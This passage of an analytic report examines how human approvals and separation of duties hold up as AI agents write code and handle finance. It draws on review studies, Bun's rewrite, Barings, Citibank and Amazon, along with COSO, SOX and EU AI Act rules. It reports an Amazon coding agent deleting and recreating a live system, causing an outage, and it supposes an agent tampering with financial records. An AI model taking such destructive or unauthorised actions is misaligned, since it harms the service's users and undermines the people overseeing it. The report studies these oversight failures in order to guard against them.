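| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, up to June 2026 | Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use; the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, up to February 2026 | The share of agent-written ones with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% |
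| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 written by agents | 61% had no recorded review; people took part in reviewing about 16% |

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Duma and colleagues' dataset includes pull requests that projects never merged, and changes that a project ignores don't need review. Duma and colleagues also note that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. Merged changes matter more for checkpoints, and Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of these changes recovered after an early period in which projects merged a lot of agents' work unchecked.

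That recovery looks weaker considering who did the reviewing. In the same data, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the author was the only person involved in 21.5% of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison reverses if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. For separation of duties, that developer should count as the author, since they asked for the change and presumably want it merged. Counted that way, agent-written code is less likely to get a second person's review.

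Reviewers may also be looking less closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. This is compatible with the recovery in coverage, because more changes can get a review even if each review is less thorough.

Bodkin and colleagues measured the depth of review by counting reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough, since it combines a median with pooled averages, but it suggests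 that review got thinner because the amount of code grew, not because reviewers stopped working.

The accounts that submit the most code get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the share fell less, to about 40%. The gap in review between AI and non-AI changes disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

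When people review agents' code, they often change it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These reviewers were not approving everything on sight, unlike many people who answer permission prompts.

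AI has not fully replaced human code reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Human reviewers may have improved the code, but maintainers may also have chosen to review changes they already wanted.

### Rules for agents

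Many open-source projects have responded with written rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and accept responsibility. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a smaller study by Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, found 19 repositories with guidelines for AI agents, 15 of which had mentioned agents before their first AI-assisted pull request. One project tells contributors that an AI summary is not enough by itself.

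Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to companies because their maintainers get changes from strangers. A company knows its employees and can set its software to block any merge a colleague hasn't approved. It can also add reviews, as Amazon did after its own incidents.

The available evidence from inside the leading AI companies is mostly what employees say. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Such remarks may describe a real change, but they don't show how many merges now lack a second person's approval or how many lacked it before.

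Bodkin and colleagues propose a new checkpoint for these companies. Independent auditors would select samples of work and ask the people responsible to explain, without AI assistance, how the work was designed and how it behaves. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. This resembles the random reviews in the earlier decision rule, but the auditors would grade people's understanding of the work rather than the work itself. Nobody has tried the proposal, so it is unknown how often teams would fail.

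### One engineer and a million lines of code

The rewrite of Bun shows that a single project can do without many hand-offs. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

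Those engineers would have had to divide the work, explain their choices and review each other's code. Sumner instead ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

| Check | Who or what did it |
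|---|---|
| Review of each piece | Two other copies of Claude |
| Testing | Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks on some systems; none skipped or deleted |
| Human reading | Sumner read the translation guides and much of the code beside the original |
| Decision to merge | Sumner, after confirming that the tests had really run |
| Checks after merging | 11 rounds of AI security review, and continuous testing with generated inputs; people review the fixes that this testing produces |

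It is less clear whether a second person approved the merge. Liu (2026), in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, says that two bots approved the pull request while the only human reviewer on the list had not yet responded. Danjou, in *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days*, gives a less specific account, writing that reviewers trusted Sumner and the tests and clicked approve, but names nobody. Liu also says that nobody has read the whole codebase, which is consistent with Sumner's claim to have read a lot of it.

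Danjou calculates that a person who reviews 200 lines an hour would need 5,046 hours, or 631 working days, to read the million lines that Bun merged. At the $60 an hour used in the earlier examples, the review would cost about $303,000, nearly twice as much as producing the code. The first stable version came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge, according to the *Bun 1.4* (2026) announcement. Ten reviewers could have read everything before then, in about 13 weeks, but the team decided in effect that tests, AI reviewers and a trial period were a better use of money.

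The results so far give some support to that decision. Sumner reports that the new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, all since repaired. One of the 19 came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The value came with a comment that a later phase would replace it. Both the AI reviewers and the tests missed the bug, and a person reading that line might well have asked whether the later phase had happened.

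Sumner is describing his own project and works for the company that sells Claude, and it is too early to know how easily people will maintain the code. The case shows that a project can make an enormous change without the usual exchanges between colleagues. It doesn't show AI removing reviews that would otherwise have happened, because Sumner says the team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand. Other engineers also had little time to object. heise's *AI Porting* reports that Sumner told critics on May 5 that there was a very high chance all of the code would be thrown out, but he merged it nine days later.

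In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the newsletter writer Gergely attributes the rewrite's success partly to an engineer who knew the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do, so a computer could compare them repeatedly. The factory has no equivalent test for purchasing decisions, such as whether a new supplier is honest or whether the plant will still need 200 cartridges next month.

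### What vendors can see of finance and purchasing

Separation of duties matters most in finance and purchasing, but there is very little data on how agents are used there. In Anthropic's study, each accounted for at most a few percent of agents' actions. Some agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic also suggests that adoption may be slower in fields such as finance and law, where checking an agent's work takes more effort than running a program to see if it works.

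Like any vendor, Anthropic sees only what passes through its own product. If an agent prepares a payment and a finance manager releases it in the bank's software, Anthropic sees only the first step, which would make human approval look rarer than it is. But Claude classified the records and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic found some human involvement in 73% of actions and treats this as an upper bound on what its data show, though the count could still miss independent approvals later in the process.

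People also appeared to be involved in a larger share of actions on the simplest tasks (87%) than on highly complex ones (67%), such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. If purchasing followed the same pattern, people would check the routine cartridge orders more often than they checked the negotiation of a two-year supply contract, which is the opposite of what an approval limit is meant to achieve.

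Vendors' data are good evidence of what users do with a product, such as how often they accept a prompt. The data can't show whether a firm used to require a second signature, or what it lost by dropping one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer with fewer interruptions. It reports that customers who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, but the most productive teams may have adopted it first. A firm's own payment records would be better evidence, because they can show who approved each invoice before and after the firm started using an agent.

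### Managers and layers of management

A firm can also lose approvals by removing the managers who give them. The usage studies don't count managers, and data on pull requests don't show whether a reviewer was the author's boss or a colleague. Much of the public discussion relies on executives' announcements instead.

In a September 2024 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each large division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. The policy was partly about checkpoints, since Jassy complained about long lines of managers who felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. But he attributed the extra layers to years of rapid hiring, and a firm could want to remove them even if it had no AI agents.

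An announced target also doesn't show whether approvals have changed. Suppose a division has 1,000 non-managers and 125 managers. To raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by 15%, it could cut the number of managers to about 109, hire 150 more non-managers, or give some managers a new job title and let them keep approving the same requests. Cutting managers might remove approvals or leave each remaining manager with more of them.

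Cost-cutting can flatten a firm without AI, just as competition did in the American companies that Guadalupe and Wulf studied. To separate the effect of agents from that of cost-cutting, researchers could compare similar departments of one company that got agents at different times. If the departments with agents lost no more managers than those still without them, the agents probably didn't cause the losses. The researchers would also need to count how many people approved a typical order.

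## Case reports of absent or bypassed approvals

The most detailed evidence about individual approvals comes from failures, because a large loss prompts investigators, courts and journalists to work out who approved what. Two of the three cases below predate AI agents, but a firm can repeat the same mistakes if it gives an agent several roles or asks people to approve the agent's work.

### Barings: one trader on both sides of the check

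Barings was a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. Administrators took it over on February 26, 1995, after a small futures subsidiary in Singapore lost more than the whole group's capital. The Board of Banking Supervision set out the findings of the official inquiry in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, presented them to Parliament in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995).

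Nick Leeson was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader. Barings had authorized him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have involved little risk. He instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. He also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork for trades, so he could change the records and hide losses in secret accounts.

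Barings had no independent checkpoint on Leeson's trades, because he both made them and ran the back office that recorded and confirmed them. He therefore did not have to bypass anyone or recruit a partner. The bank's own auditors pointed this out in August 1994 and recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do it. Leeson's apparent profits were hiding losses, but according to The Independent, the same audit noted a shortage of experienced back-office staff and warned that profits would suffer if a competitor hired him.

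Managers in London had other chances to stop the trading. They sent Singapore the money that covered the losses, but did not independently check the requests or compare them with known trades. They seem to have believed that the subsidiary was lending the money to clients. That would have meant lending over £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the supposed lending.

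One reason was that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. Leeson reported to different managers for different purposes, and each could assume that another was in charge. Pay may have been another. Gordon Brown, then the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that senior executives' pay depended heavily on profits from derivatives such as futures. If so, the people best placed to question the profits also gained from them, like the second players in Weisel and Shalvi's dice game.

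The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives figures that show how much money an earlier check could have saved.

| Date | Hidden losses so far | What Barings could have done |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | Over £20 million | Separate trading from the back office |
| August 1994 | Between the figures above and below | Follow its auditors' recommendation |
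| End of 1994 | Over £200 million | Absorb the loss, since the group had about £350 million in capital |
| Early February 1995 | Not yet enough to break the bank | Send someone independent to reconcile the accounts |
| February 27, 1995 | £827 million | Nothing |

Barings tried to reconcile the accounts early in 1995, but gave the job to a regional operations director and Leeson. The Independent reports that the bank had asked another executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but the executive declined. Most of the net losses came in the last two weeks of February, so an independent reconciliation at the start of that month might have saved the bank, even though it would have found the problem more than two years late.

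The decision rule from transaction-cost economics helps explain why managers may have thought the check was not worth its cost. Suppose a separate head of the back office would have cost, say, £100,000 a year. If the worst possible loss was £827 million, the post would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of that loss by one in 8,000. But managers who thought the trading was almost riskless might have put the worst loss at £1 million, and the post would then have to reduce the yearly chance by one in ten to pay for itself. Leeson supplied the records that could have corrected their estimate.

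The Dutch bank ING bought Barings, and the managers responsible left. The inquiry's lessons for other banks included separating duties clearly and acting quickly on weaknesses that auditors find. The Bank of England, which supervised Barings, accepted the 17 recommendations addressed to it. One proposal was to meet regularly with the heads of major banks' audit committees. The inquiry saw no need for fundamental changes to the regulatory system. Barings already knew about the relevant control but had not applied it.

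### Citibank: three approvals of the same mistake

Citibank had enough people in place, but they all approved the wrong payment. On August 11, 2020, while handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, the bank meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million. The payment also repaid principal not due for three years. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the interest payment was part of a restructuring of Revlon's loans.

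Judge Jesse Furman described the error in his 2021 ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The easiest way to process the restructuring in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal account, so that only the interest left the bank. Under the instructions, they had to fill in three fields to do this, but they filled in only one.

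Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, which it called "six-eye" approval. One employee of an outside contractor in India entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. Flexcube warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount. Because the interest had to leave the bank anyway, the warning would not have looked strange.

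Nobody bypassed this checkpoint, but all three people shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third approvals gave almost no protection against this mistake. Those approvals might still have caught a mistyped account number.

A fourth person looking at the same screen would probably have approved the payment too. The reviewers needed to see the total leaving the bank, which was about 115 times the intended amount. An automated rule that held any payment more than ten times the expected interest would have stopped this one. For this kind of error, a well-chosen software check would have worked better than three human approvals, which supports replacing some human checks with software. But the software would have needed to get the intended amount from a source other than the faulty entry.

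Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. The lenders had assumed that Revlon was repaying early, and they had little reason to look for a mistake in their favor. Furman ruled that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Barings might have survived if it had found its losses a few weeks earlier, but quick detection did not spare Citibank two years in court, because the bank could not reverse the payment by itself.

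In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in risk management and internal controls. The fine covered much more than this payment, so it isn't clear how much the mistake contributed to it. Many loan agreements now require lenders to return money that a bank sends by mistake. In the decision rule, those clauses reduce the loss from a bad payment (L) without adding another approver.

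### Amazon: the Kiro outage

Amazon's incidents involve AI agents directly, but the company disputes much of the reporting about them. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs.

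Two checkpoints, authorization before each action and approval by a second person, could have prevented the deletion. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that peer review was not mandatory.

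In its reply, Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) rather than AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon still announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

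Amazon's explanation makes the outage weaker evidence that AI agents are unusually dangerous. It has much less effect on what the outage shows about approvals, because a second person can stop a bad deletion whether the first person typed the command or asked an agent to do it. An engineer working by hand might also have hesitated before deleting a live system, which would have been another check.

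Amazon's statement leaves open whether the new safeguard requires colleagues to approve each change or only to approve who gets access. Reviewing each change would let someone refuse a deletion, but if colleagues only approve access, an engineer with legitimate access could still let an agent delete the same system.

### The March 2026 retail outages

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in Amazon's retail business in one week in March 2026. One lasted about six hours and prevented customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their account information. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous software deployment.

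Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, called engineers to a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to Roytburg's summary of the newspaper's reporting, someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide AI's role, or that someone had checked the claim and found it wrong.

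| Question | Financial Times account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did a second AWS incident involve AI tools? | Yes, at least two incidents did | First called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false"; later said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service" |
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | The briefing note listed AI-assisted changes as a factor | One incident involved an AI tool; none involved AI-written code |
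| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers? | Yes, according to the briefing note | No |

Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks the distinction between bad advice and bad code. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, since better testing of AI-written code would not correct an old wiki page. But with either bad advice or bad code, a person accepted a wrong AI output, as in the experiments on automation bias.

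A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew something that wasn't in the wiki. A colleague who read the same page, or asked the same agent, could easily have made the same mistake, just as the three people who handled Citibank's payment did. A colleague who maintained the system might have known that the page was out of date. Before AI tools, the engineer might have had to ask that person how the system worked and would then have got an incidental check along with the answer, though it's a guess whether that would have happened here.

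The outages may also have had causes unrelated to AI. Some Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate roles in October, which Roytburg describes as mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. If they did, AI tools and job cuts could both have weakened review, and the incidents alone would not be enough to tell how much each contributed.

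### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Treadwell then announced a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered 335 systems and required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. These systems directly affect customers, for example by handling orders and payments (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). The reset was meant to add "controlled friction" while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

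Amazon's internal review also found that two-person authorization had been missing or bypassed in some of the failures. A company can introduce a rule where none exists, but if engineers have bypassed an existing rule, telling them to get two reviews may achieve little unless the software blocks changes that lack them.

The reset and Amazon's statement that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools can both be true, because a rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews applies equally to code that people write by hand. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports two claims that are harder to reconcile: Treadwell's plan for senior engineers to sign off and Amazon's denial that such a requirement exists. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, or perhaps it applied only to some teams.

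The 90 days ended in June, and it is unclear whether the two-review rule remained in force. Later statements from Amazon suggest that it doesn't see more human approval as a general solution. At the end of June, Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reported that Amazon's top security engineer considered the usual model of human approval broken because "humans are not terribly consistent", especially when they repeat the same task. This view is compatible with the reset, since two people may review a change to the payment system carefully even if neither would read the fiftieth request from an agent.

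In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October memo to the company's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) recommends judging their work by long-term outcomes for customers, but acknowledges that such outcomes can be delayed, hard to measure and hard to separate from other trends. The value of an approval is hard to measure for the same reasons. Terkowitz also warns against making the number of code changes a target. Such a target would give a team reason to resent a second review even if the review prevented outages.

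Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. That schedule leaves little time to wait for colleagues, but a fast release can still have two reviewers. The speed alone does not show whether anyone on the team could have stopped the release, which is the important question for checkpoints.

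### The firms that never make the news

The Barings case is strong evidence that failing to separate duties can be disastrous. Investigators traced how Leeson used the two roles together, and auditors had identified the danger before the collapse, so the explanation doesn't depend only on hindsight. The evidence from Amazon is weaker because most of it comes from news reports about internal documents and from the company itself, which is defending its reputation and describes the March incidents as separate and unrelated.

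These cases don't show how often firms remove a check without harm. If 1,000 firms drop a second signature and five suffer a large loss as a result, journalists will write about those five and readers won't hear about the other 995. The 995 might also be less safe than they look. Barings combined Leeson's two roles for more than two years, and for most of that time its managers thought the arrangement was making them money.

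Even a 0.5% failure rate could be too high if the loss is large enough. If each failure cost $10 million, the average cost would be $50,000 per firm. Dropping the signature to save $20,000 would then be a bad decision, but a firm that did so would have a 99.5% chance of never finding out, because it would have no failure.

Firms sometimes restore checks after losses, as Amazon did twice in a few months, so removing a checkpoint isn't always permanent. But restoring a check doesn't prove that it is worthwhile, because managers face pressure to respond visibly after an outage.

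That cost also grows with the amount of code. As an illustration, suppose each of the 335 systems had 20 changes a week, and the reset added one 30-minute review to each change at $60 an hour. The extra reviews would cost about $200,000 a week, or $2.6 million over 90 days, not counting any delay. If AI tools tripled the number of changes, the 90-day cost would rise to about $7.8 million. A company could therefore sensibly introduce a second review after an outage and drop it later, even if the reviewers were just as good at finding mistakes.

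Amazon could learn more from its reset than outsiders can by comparing incidents on the 335 systems before, during and after the 90 days with incidents on systems that the rule did not cover. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because the reset began after an unusually bad week. If severe incidents normally happened once a month, they would probably be much less frequent in the spring after a week with four, whatever Amazon did, and the two-review rule could appear to have worked even if it caught no errors.

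## What control standards and law still require of humans

Amazon could decide for itself whether engineers still needed two reviews after the 90 days, but companies have less choice about some other checkpoints. An American public company's chief executive has to sign its financial reports however good its software is, and EU law will soon require people to oversee AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Neither law mentions most everyday approvals, such as the manager's signature on the factory's $9,000 order, so the factory can replace that signature if it has an adequate substitute.

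| Checkpoint | Where the requirement comes from | Can software replace the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a public company's annual and quarterly reports | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No |
| Assessing the company's controls each year | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, though software can do much of the testing |
| Overseeing high-risk AI | EU AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, but a person need not approve every output |
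| Confirming certain biometric matches | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No; it takes two people, with some exceptions |
| Changing the rules an AI agent follows | COSO's advice | COSO recommends several approvers |
| Approving a single order or payment | The company's own controls | Usually, with evidence that the replacement works |

### COSO's advice on generative AI

COSO released its guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends reading it as an extension of COSO's 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". Companies still have reason to follow the guidance, because they use that framework more than any other to evaluate control over financial reporting. A company that ignores the guidance may have to explain why to its auditors.

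Emett recommends treating a generative model's output as a claim that needs evidence, since it can sound confident and still be wrong. How much a person should check depends on how much harm an error could do, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to notice.

By that standard, the amount on an invoice is a poor guide to where a firm needs people. A wrong order for cartridges costs the factory at most $9,000, and someone at the dock will see the boxes. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing at first, but it redirects every later payment, and the factory might not notice until the supplier complains. If the factory set its approval limits only in dollars, the agent could make that change without human approval.

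COSO also wants firms to separate the people who can configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. Suppose the factory's agent pays any invoice within 2% of the purchase order. On a $9,000 order, a supplier could overcharge by $180 without anyone noticing. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks could raise the tolerance to 10%, which would allow an overcharge of $900. Over 500 such orders a year, the possible loss would rise from $90,000 to $450,000, and the manager would never have to approve a false invoice. If the same manager also reviews the agent's payments, probably nobody will question the new tolerance.

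### When management relies on AI

A manager's signature does not always count as an independent human check. In Emett's example, AI matches journal entries (the records of transactions in a firm's books) to supporting documents. Management is relying on AI if the manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's results, but not if the manager repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents this.

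When management relies on AI for a control over financial reporting, the company must meet the same standard of evidence as for its other controls. It has to record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. The company must still do this work and test the AI if a manager signs off after reading only the AI's results, so paying for the manager's time is poor value.

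Repeating a sample takes less work than repeating everything, but a small sample is weak evidence. If a manager checks 25 entries out of several thousand and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 entries and no mistakes, it could be as high as about 5%.

### The agent that reconciles accounts

Emett also describes an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts an entry on its own only if its confidence in the match is above a threshold the company has validated and the entry breaks no policy. A person reviews everything else. Changing the threshold requires several people's approval and a logged record. The company then samples the results and keeps watching for changes in the model's behavior.

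Much of the human judgment in this design goes into choosing the threshold. The figures below are illustrative. The agent handles 10,000 entries a month, and a person needs 3 minutes to review each queued entry.

| Confidence threshold | Posted without review | Wrong entries among them | Sent to a person | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,000 | 14 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 95% | 8,600 | 43 | 1,400 | 70 hours |
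| 90% | 9,400 | 94 | 600 | 30 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% removes 1,600 human reviews a month. The error rate among all automatic entries rises only from 0.2% to 0.5%, but the 1,600 newly automatic entries contain 29 errors, a rate of 1.8%. Skipping those reviews saves the firm $4,800 at $60 an hour. Assuming reviewers would have caught all 29 errors, the change pays off only if a wrong entry costs less than about $165. Going down to 90% saves another $2,400 but adds 51 errors, so that step pays off only if a wrong entry costs less than about $47.

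COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of this kind of automation. Having several approvers helps only if they see the error rate for the entries that would lose their review, because the overall rate makes each step look small. Sampling afterwards likewise helps only if it focuses on those entries. At the 95% threshold, a random sample of 100 from all the automatic entries would contain no errors about 61% of the time, compared with 16% for a sample of 100 from the entries that had just lost their review.

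A threshold also can't catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and left out an expense. The team found the omission at the end of the month by investigating figures that differed from its expectations. It then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller, who runs the accounting department, review the system's logic every time the books closed.

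### Approving rules instead of transactions

With this kind of agent, people approve the rule and software applies it to most transactions. The 1977 law on accounting controls requires reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A signature on one requisition is specific authorization, and a spending limit or confidence threshold is general authorization, so the law already allows a company to move from signatures to thresholds.

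But people who approve a threshold will never see the order for a machine that the plant is about to scrap, though they may notice that the threshold is too low. They are also less accountable for a bad payment than someone who approved it directly. An investigator could find out who approved the 95% threshold, but those people could reasonably reply that they had expected 43 errors a month and that this was one of them.

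People may take approving a rule more seriously than approving a single action because they do it less often. Claude Code's users, for example, rejected plans far more often than permission prompts. But a mistake in a rule does more damage because it repeats until somebody notices. Requiring several approvers doesn't always catch a mistake, as Citibank's Revlon payment showed.

A rule can also go wrong without anyone changing it. If a vendor updates the model, 95% confidence may no longer correspond to the error rate the company tested. Emett recommends reassessing the risk before such a change affects operations, so the company may need to validate the same threshold again for each update. COSO also recommends periodically repeating reconciliations by hand, which would help staff keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

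### Five ways to check an AI system

COSO's guidance lists five methods for checking that an AI-enabled process works. The last column is a judgment about whether each method would need a person in practice, because the guidance doesn't specify this.

| Method | What happens | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop review | Someone repeats AI's work, or reviews a sample of exceptions | The review itself |
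| Performance testing | The company runs AI on test cases, including unusual ones | Establish the right answers and decide what result is good enough |
| Multi-model validation | Software compares the outputs of independent models, or compares AI with a fixed algorithm | Resolve disagreements |
| Data analytics monitoring | Software watches for anomalies and gradual changes | Set the alert levels and respond to alerts |
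| Third-party validation | An outside organization reviews or certifies the system | Carry out or sign the review, from outside the company |

Of the five methods, only human review can require a person to look at a particular transaction before it goes ahead. A company could use the other four without anyone reading an ordinary entry. Emett lets the company choose the combination based on the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls in place.

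The guidance recommends first asking whether ordinary software would be more reliable than AI. For example, the factory could use AI to read a supplier's badly scanned delivery note and simple software to compare the quantity with the order.

### Signatures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The law requires some signatures regardless of what the tests show. Under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and about any fraud by managers or by employees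 with a significant role in those controls.

Under Section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the limits are $5 million and 20 years. Section 404 still requires a yearly assessment of controls, with an outside audit at larger companies.

None of these duties requires a person to approve each purchase. A public company could have agents place, match, approve and pay for every order if its managers could show that the controls over the process worked. The officers don't have to check the entries themselves, but they need some basis for what they sign. Many companies therefore have lower-level managers sign similar statements, which gives those managers a reason to ask what the agents have been doing.

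Showing that a control works is harder if it depends on generative AI. The auditing standard AS 2201 lets auditors reuse their test of a fully automated control in later years if they can confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company manages software changes properly. Ford's three-item match might well have qualified. A generative model can give different answers to the same question, and its vendor can change it, so an old test is weaker evidence that the control still works. A company that replaces clerks with such a model may have to spend part of the savings on testing.

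The Act's wording on fraud also refers to the managers and employees who run controls, and an AI agent that tampers with records is neither. If the tampering was serious enough, officers would probably have to report it as a weakness in the company's controls rather than as fraud.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

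- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles make sure that somebody can step in, but they do not generally require a person to approve each output. EU data-protection law separately limits fully automated decisions with serious effects on people.

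The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, education and judging individuals' creditworthiness, and some for policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that buys filter cartridges would not normally fall into it, but the same agent normally would if the factory used it to rank job applicants.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd from camera footage. The organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Agencies in these areas are among the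 most likely users, so the rule may apply to far fewer matches than it first appears.

A second person checking a match adds less if they copy the first, as with two people approving an order. If each alone would confirm 20% of wrong matches, both would confirm 4% when judging independently, but 12% if the second copied the first person's answer half the time. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and accepts automatic logs as a sufficient record of their checks. These logs can show that two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully the second person looked at the face.

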